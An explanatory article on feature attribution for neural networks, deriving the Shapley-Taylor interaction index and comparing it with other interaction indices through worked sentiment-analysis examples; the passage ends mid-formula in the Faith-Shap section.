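# Shapley-Taylor interaction indices for explaining neural networks, and how to estimate them with few model evaluations

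## What are Shapley values and feature interactions?

Feature attribution explains one output of a machine-learning model by dividing it among the parts of the input, such as the words of a sentence or the patches of an image. Much of the field takes its rule for dividing from cooperative game theory, which studies how players should share what they earn together. The best-known rule is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in the early 1950s. It gives each player a single share. Interaction indices, such as the Shapley-Taylor index, also score pairs and larger groups, so an effect that two features have only in combination gets its own score.

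### Turning a prediction into a value function

Suppose a neural network rates the sentiment of a sentence from −1 (hostile) to 1 (favourable) and gives "The film is not good" a score of −0.5. One way to find out how the words produced that score is to remove some of them and run the network again. A coalition is a subset T of the set N of all n features, which here are the words. The value function v(T) is the network's output when only the features in T remain, so v(N) is the original prediction, −0.5, and v(∅) is the output with every feature removed.

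The value function v is specific to one network and one input, so a different sentence has a different v. Shapley values and interaction indices depend on the network only through v. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) describes how, once v is defined, features can be treated as players and the theorems of game theory apply.

The analyst chooses what counts as a feature. In *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers*, Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025) form coalitions only from a text's original tokens (its words or word pieces) and exclude special tokens, such as the classification token that the network adds. With five words as features, the film sentence has 2⁵ = 32 coalitions. To keep the arithmetic short, we keep "The film is" in place throughout and add or remove only "not" and "good", which leaves four coalitions.

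Most networks accept only complete inputs, so we need a convention for removing a feature. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) found that 26 explanation methods are based on feature removal and that together they use more than a dozen conventions. For text, the simplest is to delete the word and run the network on the shorter sentence. Another is to replace the feature with a fixed stand-in. In *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2020) use a zero embedding (an embedding is the list of numbers a network uses to represent a word), a word outside the network's vocabulary, or the feature's average value over the training data. For images, the stand-in may be grey pixels.

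Marginalisation replaces the missing feature with many values instead of one and averages the outputs. The marginal version draws these values from the data regardless of the remaining features. The conditional version draws them from their distribution given the remaining features, so v(T) is the expected output given the values of the features in T. This is harder to compute because it requires modelling how the features depend on each other. Other conventions take even more computation, such as training a separate model for every coalition or filling in missing features with a generative model.

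A proper convention has to make v(T) independent of the values outside T. Blurring part of an image fails this test, according to *Explaining by Removing*, since a large object such as a mountain survives the blur. Any convention that passes the test gives a legitimate value function, but different conventions give different ones, and the scores change with them. (Some also feed the network inputs unlike anything it saw in training, which is a separate worry.)

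### The Shapley value

*The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) defines the value through a random ordering of the players, with every order equally likely. Each player's credit is the amount by which they raise the worth of the group already there, and their value is the average credit over all orders. One example in the paper has a landlord who owns a cornfield and peasants who own only their labour. A landlord who comes first adds nothing, because nobody is there to work the field, while one who comes last adds the whole harvest.

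For a network, the procedure starts from v(∅) and puts the features back one at a time. Grouping the orderings by which features precede feature i gives the formula

φ(i) = Σ [t! (n − t − 1)! / n!] · [v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T)],

where the sum runs over every coalition T without i, and t is the size of T. The second bracket is the marginal contribution of i to T. The first is the share of orderings in which exactly the members of T come before i: they can stand in t! orders, the features after i in (n − t − 1)! orders, and there are n! orders in all. The same weight equals 1/n divided by the number of coalitions of size t that lack i. So one can also think of choosing a size from 0 to n − 1 at random, and then a coalition of that size.

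Here are invented scores for two networks that agree on the full sentence.

| Words present besides "The film is" | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| "not" | 0.0 | −0.6 |
| "good" | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| "not" and "good" | −0.5 | −0.5 |

In network A, "not" contributes 0.0 − 0.1 = −0.1 when it comes first and −0.5 − 0.8 = −1.3 when it comes second. Its Shapley value is the average, −0.7. "Good" contributes 0.7 when it comes first and −0.5 when it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.1.

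Shapley showed that his rule is the only one that satisfies a short list of requirements, or axioms. In the form now usual in machine learning there are four:

- Linearity: if one value function is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs, and multiplying v by a constant multiplies every score by it.
- Symmetry: two features that make the same difference to every coalition get the same score.
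- Dummy: a feature that makes no difference to any coalition gets zero.
- Efficiency: the scores add up to v(N) − v(∅).

Efficiency holds because the contributions along any one ordering add up to v(N) − v(∅). In network A, the scores sum to −0.7 + 0.1 = −0.6, which is the change from v(∅) = 0.1 to v(N) = −0.5. The uniqueness holds only for scores given to single features. Tsai and colleagues explain that when groups also receive scores, many rules satisfy the natural extensions of these axioms, which is why there are competing interaction indices.

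The axioms apply to v and need not hold for the network behind it. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, show this with a model that outputs y² and ignores its other input, x. The prediction to explain has x = 5 and y = 5, a very rare combination; in all the other data x is 1 and y is 1 or 2, equally often. Under conditional marginalisation, v(∅) is close to 2.5, the average output. Only the case being explained has x = 5, so v({x}) is already 25, and v({y}) is 25 for the same reason. The two features share the increase of 22.5 equally, so x gets 11.25 although the model never uses it. If missing features were replaced with fixed values instead, x would get zero. The same thing happened on real data, where a linear model of diabetes progression ignored seven of its ten features but conditional marginalisation still gave those seven non-zero scores.

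Sundararajan and Najmi take this as an argument for fixed stand-ins. *InstaSHAP* (2025) leans the other way, arguing that fixed stand-ins and marginal averages put too much weight on the model's algebra and too little on the data's statistics. The disagreement is partly about what one wants explained. Someone checking whether a loan model uses a forbidden feature needs the zero, while 11.25 may be enough for someone who wants to know what x = 5 reveals about the likely output.

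### What single scores hide

In network B, "not" contributes −0.7 and "good" contributes 0.1, whichever word comes first. Its Shapley values are therefore −0.7 and 0.1, the same as network A's, even though the networks work differently. Network A scores "good" highly unless "not" appears beside it, which is how negation should work. Network B lowers the sentence's score because it contains "not", and would presumably do the same to "not bad". Shapley values don't distinguish these two cases, so Dhamdhere and colleagues use negation to motivate interaction scores. A sentiment network that shows no interaction between "not" and "good" needs fixing.

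The number that separates the networks is the discrete derivative of the pair. It takes the output with both words, subtracts the outputs with each word alone, and adds back the output with neither, which the subtraction has removed twice:

- Network A: −0.5 − 0.0 − 0.8 + 0.1 = −1.2
- Network B: −0.5 + 0.6 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0

Equivalently, the interaction between two words is how much one changes the other's contribution. In network A, "good" contributes 0.7 without "not" and −0.5 with it, a drop of 1.2.

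A positive derivative means that the features do more together than separately, and a negative one means that they do less. The sign does not show why. Suppose a review contains both "great" and "superb", and the score is 0.1 with neither word, 0.8 with either one alone and 0.9 with both. The derivative is 0.9 − 0.8 − 0.8 + 0.1 = −0.6, again negative, but here because the second word is redundant, not because it reverses the first. Fujimoto, Kojadinovic and Marichal interpret the sign as complementarity or redundancy in *Axiomatic characterizations of probabilistic and cardinal-probabilistic interaction indices*. Distinguishing redundancy from negation also requires the single-word outputs.

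For a set S of any size, in the presence of a coalition T that shares no member with it, the discrete derivative is

Δ_S v(T) = Σ (−1)^(s − l) · v(T ∪ L),

where the sum runs over all subsets L of S, and s and l are the sizes of S and L. A single feature gives back the marginal contribution. A pair needs four values of v and a triple eight. The signs alternate so that the effects of all smaller subsets cancel and only what the whole set does jointly remains.

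The derivative can depend on T. Suppose the sentence also contained "very", and the joint effect of "not" and "good" were −1.2 without "very" and −1.5 with it. The derivative of the three words together would be the difference, −0.3. If the difference were zero, the three words would have no simultaneous interaction, but "not" and "good" would still interact as a pair. Fujimoto and colleagues insist on this distinction.

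### Möbius coefficients and unanimity games

The Möbius coefficient of a set S, written m(S), is its discrete derivative at the empty coalition, Δ_S v(∅). Game theorists also call these coefficients dividends. For the empty set, m(∅) is just v(∅). Network A has four:

- m(∅) = 0.1
- m("not") = 0.0 − 0.1 = −0.1
- m("good") = 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7
- m("not", "good") = −1.2

The value v(T) is the sum of the coefficients of all subsets of T, including the empty set and T itself. "Not" alone gives 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.0, "good" alone gives 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8, and both words give 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5, as in the table. The coefficients keep all the information in v, so they are no more compact than v. With n features, there are 2ⁿ coefficients, one for each coalition.

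The unanimity game of a set R is worth 1 when every member of R is present and 0 otherwise, so it models a pure joint effect. Grabisch, Marichal and Roubens explain in *Equivalent Representations of Set Functions* that every value function can be written in exactly one way as a weighted sum of unanimity games, with the Möbius coefficients as weights. The results of a linear attribution rule on unanimity games therefore determine its results on every network.

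This gives a quick route to the Shapley value. In the unanimity game of R, features outside R never matter, so by the dummy axiom they get zero. The members of R are interchangeable, so by symmetry they get equal scores, and by efficiency those scores add up to 1. Each member therefore gets 1/r, where r is the size of R. Adding up over all the games,

φ(i) = Σ m(R) / r, over every set R that contains i.

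*Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) reaches the same conclusion by expanding the marginal contributions. It shows that a feature's score is the sum of all interaction terms that include it, each divided by the number of features in the term. In network A, each word gets half of the joint −1.2, so "not" scores −0.1 − 0.6 = −0.7 and "good" scores 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1. The score of "good" is near zero because its half of the negative interaction nearly cancels its own strong positive effect.

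The coefficients also determine discrete derivatives elsewhere. Grabisch and colleagues show that Δ_S v(T) is the sum of m(S ∪ L) over all subsets L of T, so the joint effect of a pair inside a long sentence includes effects of triples and larger sets. An interaction index that scores only small groups needs a rule for assigning those larger effects, and the Shapley-Taylor index provides one.

### Budget, bias, variance and error

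A model evaluation computes the value function v(T) for one coalition T. It usually takes one forward pass (one run of the network on one input), though marginalisation takes many. The budget m is the number of evaluations that an estimator may use. With two features, four evaluations cover every coalition, but the number of coalitions doubles with each added feature, so for realistic inputs an estimator can evaluate only a sample of them.

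Bias is the difference between the average estimate, over many repetitions of the sampling, and the exact score. Variance is the average squared distance of the estimates from their average. The mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared difference between the estimated and exact scores. For a single score, it equals the squared bias plus the variance. For a whole explanation, it is averaged over all the scores.

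Two ways of estimating the score of "not" in network A, each with a budget of two model evaluations, illustrate the difference between bias and variance. The first picks one ordering at random and takes the contribution of "not" in it, which is −0.1 or −1.3 with equal chance. These average to the exact score of −0.7, so the method is unbiased, but each estimate is off by 0.6 and the variance is 0.36. The second always measures the contribution of "not" by removing it from the full sentence, which gives −1.3. It has no variance and a bias of −0.6, so its MSE is also 0.36. Averaging over more random orderings reduces the first method's error, but repeating the second gives the same estimate every time.

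In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) call an estimator consistent if it recovers the exact scores when given all 2ⁿ coalitions. They report errors as relative MSE, which is the sum of squared errors divided by the sum of squared exact scores. An estimator that always returns zero would have a relative MSE of 1.

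## What does the Shapley-Taylor index measure?

The Shapley-Taylor index (STI) scores every group of features up to a chosen size k, called the explanation order. With k = 2, a 15-word sentence gets 15 single-word scores and 105 pair scores, which add up to v(N) − v(∅). This total includes the joint effects of three or more words, even though those larger groups have no scores of their own. The index adds these effects to the pair scores, and most of its distinctive properties follow from this rule.

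### Definition by random orderings

Dhamdhere and colleagues define the index with the same random orderings that define the Shapley value. The rule depends on the size of the group S:

- If S has fewer than k members, its score is its discrete derivative at the empty coalition, Δ_S v(∅). This is the Möbius coefficient m(S), and the ordering makes no difference to it.
- If S has exactly k members, its score is the average of Δ_S v(T) over all orderings, where T is the set of features that come before every member of S.

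For an example, let "very" be a third removable word in the film sentence, and suppose that network A gives these scores:

| Words present besides "The film is" | Network A |
|---|---|
| none | 0.1 |
| "not" | 0.0 |
| "very" | 0.1 |
| "good" | 0.8 |
| "not", "very" | 0.0 |
| "not", "good" | −0.5 |
| "very", "good" | 1.0 |
| "not", "very", "good" | −0.6 |

As before, the joint effect of "not" and "good" is −1.2 without "very" and −1.5 with it. For k = 2, T contains "very" only if "very" comes before both of the other words, which happens in a third of the orderings. In the rest, "very" comes in the middle or last, and T is empty. The score of the pair is therefore (2/3)(−1.2) + (1/3)(−1.5) = −1.3.

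With more features, there are more possible sets T, and counting orderings gives the weight of each. If exactly the members of T come before all of S, they fill the first t places in any of t! orders. One of the k members of S comes next, and the other n − t − 1 features follow in any order. That makes k · t! (n − t − 1)! orderings out of n!, so for a group of size k

STI(S) = Σ (k/n) / C(n − 1, t) · Δ_S v(T),

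where the sum runs over every coalition T that shares no member with S, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. In the example, n = 3 and k = 2, so the weights are 2/3 for the empty coalition and (2/3)/2 = 1/3 for "very", as before.

Setting k = 1 turns the weight into (1/n)/C(n − 1, t), which is the Shapley weight, so the STI of order 1 is the Shapley value. At the other extreme, k = n, every score is a Möbius coefficient. Here are the scores of network A at each order:

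| Group | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" | −0.8 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| "good" | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| "very" | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| "not", "good" | – | −1.3 | −1.2 |
| "very", "good" | – | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| "not", "very" | – | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| all three | – | – | −0.3 |
| Sum | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.7 |

The score of "good" rises from 0.1 to 0.7 once the negation has its own entry. At k = 2, a single-word score measures the word's effect when every other removable word is missing, so it differs from a Shapley value. Single-word scores do not change at larger k. Going from k = 2 to k = 3 changes only the pair scores and adds a score for the triple.

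The weights also favour small coalitions. In a random ordering of the features, any feature outside S comes before all k members of S with probability 1/(k + 1), which is one half for a Shapley value and one third for a pair. In a sentence of 20 words, the score for a pair therefore averages over contexts that typically contain about six of the other 18 words.

*Interaction Tensor SHAP* (Hasegawa and Okada, 2025) describes the index both as an average over permutations and as an average over subsets. Either way, the exact calculation grows exponentially, because the sum for a single pair already uses all 2ⁿ coalitions.

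### Why four axioms are not enough

The four Shapley axioms extend to groups of features. Linearity is unchanged, and symmetry means that relabelling the features only relabels the scores. Under the dummy axiom, a feature that adds the same amount to every coalition gets that amount as its own score, and every larger group that contains it gets zero. Efficiency requires the scores of all non-empty groups up to size k to add up to v(N) − v(∅).

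To see what these axioms leave open, consider the unanimity game of a set R with r members, worth 1 only when all of R is present. Let k = 2. Dummy gives zero to every group with a member outside R. By symmetry, each member of R gets the same score a, and each pair inside R the same score b. Efficiency then requires

r · a + [r(r − 1)/2] · b = 1,

which is one equation with two unknowns. For r = 3 it reduces to a + b = 1/3. The STI has a = 0 and b = 1/3. One could also choose a = 1/3 and b = 0, which gives the ordinary Shapley values and declares that no pair ever interacts. That would be useless as an interaction index, but it satisfies all four axioms.

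A less trivial alternative applies the Shapley value twice. Each feature's Shapley value depends on which features are present, so one can divide it among the features again. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) shows that, for a unanimity game on a set R of r features, this gives 1/r² to each member of R and 2/r² to each pair in R. The total is 1, as efficiency requires. But if R contains only "not" and "good", the pair gets 1/2 and each word gets 1/4, even though neither word has any effect alone.

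Dhamdhere and colleagues add a fifth axiom, interaction distribution, to single out one index. It requires that in the unanimity game of R, or any multiple of it, every proper subset of R with fewer than k members gets zero.

The axiom has two requirements, and the first is easier to justify. It is that a joint effect of k or fewer features should be assigned to exactly those features. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn state this separately as a weaker axiom, and it is hard to object to. The double Shapley value violates it, and the example of "not" and "good" shows why that is awkward. The second requirement is that an effect of more than k features should be assigned only to groups of size k, not to smaller ones. This is more of a choice, because the three-way effect in the film sentence involves "good" just as much as it involves the pair "not" and "good", and someone could reasonably want the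 single word to get a share. Tsai and colleagues object to the STI for this reason, and their Faith-Shap index keeps the first requirement but drops the second.

### The uniqueness proof and the Möbius form

With the fifth axiom in place, only one index remains. By linearity, it is enough to prove this for unanimity games.

If R has at most k members, any group with a member outside R gets zero by the dummy axiom, and any smaller group inside R gets zero by the interaction distribution axiom. Only R is left, so by efficiency it gets the full value of 1.

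If R has more than k members, it is too large to have a score, and groups inside it with fewer than k members again get zero. Only the C(r, k) groups of exactly k members inside R remain. Their scores are equal by symmetry, so by efficiency each gets 1/C(r, k). For example, at k = 2, a joint effect of five features is split equally among their ten pairs, so each pair gets a tenth of it.

This shows that no other index can satisfy the axioms. We still have to check that the STI does, and the only nontrivial part is efficiency when R has k or more members. In any one ordering, for a group S of size k, Δ_S v(T) is 1 if S lies inside R and all the other members of R are in T, and otherwise it is 0. So only the group formed by the last k members of R to arrive gets credit, just as the Shapley value credits the last one. The scores therefore add up to 1 within each ordering, before any averaging.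 *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) points out that efficiency therefore still holds if we replace the uniform distribution over orderings with any other. Symmetry, however, is generally lost.

Multiplying each unanimity game by its Möbius coefficient and adding up gives the Möbius form of the index:

- STI(S) = m(S), if S has fewer than k members;
- STI(S) = Σ m(R) / C(r, k) over every set R that contains S, if S has exactly k members.

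The sum includes R = S, whose coefficient counts in full because C(k, k) = 1. For "not" and "good" at k = 2, the pair's coefficient is −1.2 and the triple's is −0.3, so the score is −1.2 − 0.3/3 = −1.3. When k = 1, the divisor is r and the formula gives the Shapley value.

Dhamdhere and colleagues derive the closed form from here instead of by counting orderings. They write each m(S ∪ W) as an alternating sum of the derivatives Δ_S v(U) over the subsets U of W, and collect the terms that multiply the same Δ_S v(U). Since 1/C(w + k, k) equals k∫₀¹ xʷ(1 − x)ᵏ⁻¹ dx, where w is the size of W, these terms form a binomial expansion under the integral sign. This simplifies to k∫₀¹ xᵘ(1 − x)ⁿ⁻ᵘ⁻¹ dx, where u is the size of U, which equals (k/n)/C(n − 1, u).

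### The link to Taylor series

Taylor's theorem expresses the value of a function at one point using its derivatives at another, plus a remainder that makes the formula exact. A value function has no ordinary derivatives because each feature is either present or absent, so the first step is to extend the function to values between absent and present.

Let each feature i be present with probability xᵢ, independently of the others. The expected output is

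f(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ v(T) · (product of xᵢ over i in T) · (product of 1 − xᵢ over i not in T),

with the sum over all coalitions T. Game theorists call f the multilinear extension of v. When every probability is 0 or 1, it agrees with v. Multiplying out the brackets leaves one term for each Möbius coefficient. For the two-word version of network A, with x for "not" and y for "good", it is f = 0.1 − 0.1x + 0.7y − 1.2xy. No variable ever appears squared.

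Next, give all features the same probability t and let t rise from 0 to 1. This traces the diagonal of the cube of probabilities, from the empty sentence to the full one, and reduces f to a function of one variable, g(t) = f(t, …, t), with g(0) = v(∅) and g(1) = v(N). For the three-word sentence,

g(t) = 0.1 + 0.6t − 1.0t² − 0.3t³.

The coefficient 0.6 is the sum of the three single-word Möbius coefficients, −1.0 is the sum for the three pairs, and −0.3 is the Möbius coefficient of the triple.

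Taylor's theorem at t = 0, stopped before order k, now gives

g(1) = g(0) + g′(0) + … + g⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾(0)/(k − 1)! + ∫₀¹ [(1 − t)ᵏ⁻¹/(k − 1)!] · g⁽ᵏ⁾(t) dt.

For any order j below k, the chain rule gives the jth derivative of g as the sum of all jth partial derivatives of f. Those that differentiate twice by the same variable are zero, because f has no squares. Each group of j different variables appears in j! orderings, which cancels the j! in the denominator of the Taylor term. This leaves one partial derivative of f at the origin for each group S of size j, and it equals m(S). The Taylor terms below order k are therefore the lower-order STI scores, grouped by size.

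The remainder splits up in the same way. Write Δ_S f for the partial derivative of f with respect to every variable in S. Each group S of size k then contributes

∫₀¹ k(1 − t)ᵏ⁻¹ · Δ_S f(t, …, t) dt,

and this is its STI score. To check, take the unanimity game of a set R that contains S. There Δ_S f is tʳ⁻ᵏ, and the integral comes to 1/C(r, k), the share found above. (The last step of the proof in the preprint has the beta function B(w + 1, k), where w is the size of R. It should be B(w − k + 1, k).)

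Random arrival times also show directly why this integral matches the definition by orderings. If each feature arrives at a random time between 0 and 1, the features arrive in a random order. The first member of S arrives at time t with probability density k(1 − t)ᵏ⁻¹. Each feature outside S is already present at that time with probability t, so Δ_S f(t, …, t) is the expected joint effect of S when added to the features already present.

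For k = 2 in the film sentence, the lower terms are g(0) = 0.1 and g′(0) = 0.6. The remainder is ∫₀¹ (1 − t)(−2.0 − 1.8t) dt = −1.3, which is also the sum of the three pair scores in the table. The remainder is part of the explanation here, whereas in most uses of Taylor's theorem it is an error, ideally small enough to ignore. Because it contains everything the lower terms miss, the top-order scores include effects of every size from k upwards.

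The weight k(1 − t)ᵏ⁻¹ is specific to this index. Fujimoto and colleagues had already proved that each index in a family of interaction indices is an average along this diagonal with its own weighting of t. *TN-SHAP-G* (2026) writes the older Shapley interaction index (SII) for pairs as the unweighted integral. The STI of a pair has the weight 2(1 − t), which is greatest at the empty sentence and falls to zero at the full sentence.

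### A three-way cross and a majority vote

Dhamdhere and colleagues test the index on two small functions whose workings are plain to see. In one, each of three features adds 1 to the output, and all three together add a further c:

v = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + c · x₁x₂x₃,

where xᵢ is 1 if feature i is present and 0 if not. Statisticians call the last term a cross. The single coefficients are 1, the pair coefficients are 0 and the coefficient of the triple is c. At k = 2, each feature scores 1 and each pair c/3. The orderings give the same answer: features 1 and 2 have no joint effect when feature 3 is absent and a joint effect of c when it is present, and feature 3 comes before both a third of the time. The scores add up to 3 + c, the output with all three features.

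At k = 1, each feature would score 1 + c/3, so the cross term would be indistinguishable from a larger individual effect. Using k = 2 separates these effects, which is the purpose of the index. This does not mean that features 1 and 2 interact as a pair, because when only those two are present, the output is the sum of their separate effects for any c.

The other function is a majority vote, worth 1 if at least two of three features are present and 0 otherwise. One feature alone is worth 0, so every single-feature score at k = 2 is 0. The three pair scores are equal by symmetry and must add up to 1, so each is 1/3. The derivatives give the same result. For features 1 and 2 with feature 3 absent, the joint effect is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1, because both are needed for a majority. With feature 3 present, either one is enough, so the joint effect is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. The weighted average is (2/3)(1)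 + (1/3)(−1) = 1/3. For a majority vote among n > 2 features, by the same symmetry, each pair scores 2/(n(n − 1)) and each single feature scores 0. Dhamdhere and colleagues conclude that majority functions are entirely a matter of interaction, which seems right.

But the unanimity game of the same three features, which is worth 1 only if all three are present, has the same scores as the majority vote at k = 2: 0 for each single feature and 1/3 for each pair. At this k, the STI therefore can't distinguish a model that needs any two of the features from one that needs all three. The scores differ only at k = 3, where the majority vote has 1 for each pair and −2 for the triple, while the unanimity game has 0 for each pair and 1 for the triple. Shapley values likewise failed to distinguish networks A and B in the sentiment example, and a larger k solved that problem too.

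### How to read a pair score

A pair score is in the units of the model's output. At k = 2, it is an average of the pair's discrete derivatives over contexts, with the weights above. A positive score means that, on average, one feature raises the other's contribution, and a negative score means that it lowers it.

Redundancy gave a negative sign for "great" and "superb", but it can also give a positive one. Suppose that a review contains "dull" and "tedious", and that the network's score is 0.1 with neither word, −0.5 with either alone and −0.6 with both. The words are largely redundant, but their joint effect is −0.6 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.1 = +0.5. It is positive because the first word lowers the score by 0.6 and the second lowers it by only 0.1 more. A pair score with the same sign as both single scores therefore means that the features reinforce each other, and one with the opposite sign means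 that they overlap or cancel.

Two features that interact can still have a score of zero, because their joint effects can cancel in the average. In a three-feature model, if two features have a joint effect of 1 without the third and −2 with it, their STI at k = 2 is (2/3)(1) + (1/3)(−2) = 0, even though they interact in every context.

The bigger difficulty is that each pair score includes a share of the effects involving more than two features. In the film sentence, "not" and "very" score −0.1 at k = 2. They have no joint effect without "good", and the −0.1 is their one-third share of the three-way effect. Such a share can even reverse the sign of a pair's score. Subtracting x₁x₂ from the cross with c = 6 gives features 1 and 2 a negative joint effect unless feature 3 is present. The pair's own coefficient is −1, but its share of the cross is +2, so its score is +1.

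Dhamdhere and colleagues acknowledge this and call the top-order scores "reductive". They note that the Shapley value is even more reductive, because it folds interactions of every size into the scores of single features. Raising k makes the scores below the top order exact for their own groups, but it requires more computation and produces a longer explanation. For the 15-word sentence, going from k = 2 to k = 3 adds 455 triples to the existing 120 scores. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call the STI "top-distributing" and regard its emphasis on groups of size k as a strength or a weakness, depending on what the reader wants to know.

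They also question the equal shares. Consider a model that outputs x₁¹⁰⁰ · x₂, with both inputs at 2 and with 0 standing for a missing feature. The output is 2¹⁰¹, but it is 0 if either input is missing, so v is symmetric in the two inputs and each gets half of the credit at k = 1. Integrated gradients, a gradient-based method, gives x₁ 100/101 of the credit. The STI has this limitation at every order. If the product included a third input, each pair would get a third of the joint effect at k = 2, whatever the exponents.

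The part of a pair's score that comes from groups of three or more features is its STI at k = 2 minus the pair's own coefficient, m(S). Computing m(S) takes only four model evaluations, all with every other feature absent. For "not" and "good", the larger groups contribute −0.1 of the −1.3 score, so negation is an effect of the pair itself. For "not" and "very", they contribute the entire score.

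## How do other interaction indices differ?

Several other interaction indices start from the same discrete derivatives as the Shapley-Taylor index (STI). They differ in how they weight the coalitions T to which a group is added, and therefore in how they distribute the effects of more than k features. Most of the disagreement disappears if a model has no such effects. Bordt and von Luxburg (2023) prove in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* that the STI, the k-Shapley values and Faith-Shap give identical scores for any model that is a sum of functions of at most k features each. This holds if the values of missing features are drawn independently of the remaining features, or if the features themselves are independent.

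### The Shapley interaction index

Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens published the general form of the Shapley interaction index (SII) in 1999. For a group S of any size s,

SII(S) = Σ [t! (n − s − t)! / (n − s + 1)!] · Δ_S v(T),

where the sum runs over every coalition T that shares no member with S. Dhamdhere and colleagues describe the random process behind these weights: fuse S into one artificial player, put the players in random order, and take the derivative of S at the set of players who come before it. Every size of T from 0 to n − s is then equally likely. For "not" and "good" in the film sentence, the SII is therefore the plain average of their joint effects without and with "very", which is −1.35. The STI was −1.3.

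Linearity, symmetry and dummy do not uniquely determine this index, so Grabisch and Roubens added a recursive axiom, which determines a group's score from the scores of smaller groups. Under this axiom, a pair's score equals the Shapley value of one feature when the other is always present, minus its Shapley value when the other is always absent. With "not" always present, "good" contributes −0.5 or −0.6, depending on whether "very" is already present, so its Shapley value is the average, −0.55. With "not" always absent, it contributes 0.7 or 0.9, which average to 0.8. The difference is again −1.35.

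Critics call the recursive axiom a technical device that exists only to make the index unique. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* prefers an alternative axiom from Fujimoto and colleagues about partnerships, which are groups whose members change nothing until all of them are present. Because a partnership behaves like a single player, its interaction score should equal the score it would get if its members were merged into one player. This requirement seems reasonable, but the STI does not meet it.

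The SII does not satisfy efficiency across groups. Its single-feature scores are the ordinary Shapley values, which already add up to v(N) − v(∅), and the pair scores are added to that sum. In the film sentence, the single-feature scores sum to −0.7, which is the whole change in the output, and the pair scores add another −1.45.

Whether that is a defect depends on what the scores are for. In game theory, the Shapley value determines how much each player is paid, and it would make no sense to pay two players separately and then pay them again as a pair. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations* therefore treats the SII as extra information about which groups interact strongly, rather than as a share of the total. In machine learning there are no payments to make, and a model's direct effects and joint effects are separate parts of its behaviour, so it is more useful to divide the total among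 both.

### k-Shapley values

The k-Shapley values restore efficiency by correcting the SII. Bordt and von Luxburg, who call them n-Shapley values, define them step by step, starting from the Shapley values at k = 1:

- If S has exactly k members, Φₖ(S) = SII(S).
- If S has fewer, Φₖ(S) = Φₖ₋₁(S) + B(k − s) · Σ SII(R), where the sum runs over every group R of size k that contains S.

The B(j) are the Bernoulli numbers, starting with B(1) = −1/2, B(2) = 1/6 and B(3) = 0. According to *KernelSHAP-IQ* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024), only these coefficients make the scores add up correctly. At k = 2, each feature's score is its Shapley value minus half the sum of the SIIs of the pairs that contain it. "Good" has a Shapley value of 0.1 and pair scores of −1.35 with "not" and 0.05 with "very", so it gets 0.1 + 0.65 = 0.75. "Not" gets −0.05 and "very" gets 0.05. Adding the pair scores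 to these three gives the required total of −0.7.

The recursive axiom now holds only for groups of size k, because the correction changes the values for all smaller groups. The correction can also overshoot, as in the four-way cross below.

### The Banzhaf interaction index

The Banzhaf interaction index gives every coalition the same weight:

BII(S) = (1/2)ⁿ⁻ˢ · Σ Δ_S v(T).

This amounts to tossing a fair coin for each feature outside S to decide whether it is present. The index satisfies 2-efficiency instead of efficiency, meaning that if two features are merged into one, the merged feature's score is the sum of the two original scores. In the generalised version, the same holds for the scores of groups that contain the merged feature.

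Patel, Strobel and Zick (2020), in *High Dimensional Model Explanations*, argue that explanations of machine-learning models need this property. One parser may keep "isn't" as a single token while another splits it into "is" and "n't", and the scores of the two pieces should add up to the score of the whole. Shapley values lack this property. If four features produce an output of 1 only when all are present, each has a Shapley value of 1/4, but merging two of them gives the merged feature 1/3 instead of 1/2. Banzhaf scores do add up, since each feature has 1/8 before the merge and the merged feature has 1/4. The argument is weaker than it looks, though, because the axiom compares two groupings within one value function v, and a network that reads the sentence through a different parser may give different outputs, which changes v.

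Patel and colleagues also replace linearity with monotonicity. If a group's derivatives are at least as large in one model as in another at every T, and larger somewhere, its score must be larger too. The STI meets this condition for groups of size k but not for smaller ones. In the model c · x₁x₂x₃ with k = 3, features 1 and 2 have an STI of 0 whatever c is, although a larger c strengthens their joint effect whenever feature 3 is present. (The Banzhaf score for this pair is c/2. The preprint prints c, which its own formula contradicts.)

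The drawback of 2-efficiency is that even the single-feature scores need not add up to the change in the output. In the four-feature example, they sum to 1/2.

### Faith-Shap

Tsai and colleagues begin from a different property of Shapley values. Suppose that one predicts v(T) by adding up v(∅) and the scores of the features in T. Under a suitable weighting of the coalitions, the Shapley values are the scores that make the squared error smallest. Faith-Shap extends the prediction to groups and chooses all scores up to order k together, to minimise

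Σ μ(T) · [v(T) − Σ E(S)]²,

where the inner sum runs over every group S inside T with at most k members, including the empty set. The weight μ(T) is proportional to (n − 1) / [C(n, t) · t · (n − t)], which is largest for very small and very large coalitions. For the empty and the full coalition the weight is infinite, so the prediction has to be exact there, and that is what efficiency requires. *TT-FSI* (2026) notes that if v has no effects above order k, the prediction is exact everywhere.

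Tsai and colleagues prove that among all indices that solve a regression of this form, only one satisfies linearity, symmetry, dummy and efficiency. Its scores are

FSI(S) = m(S) + (−1)ᵏ⁻ˢ · [s/(k + s)] · C(k, s) · Σ [C(r − 1, k) / C(r + k − 1, k + s)] · m(R),

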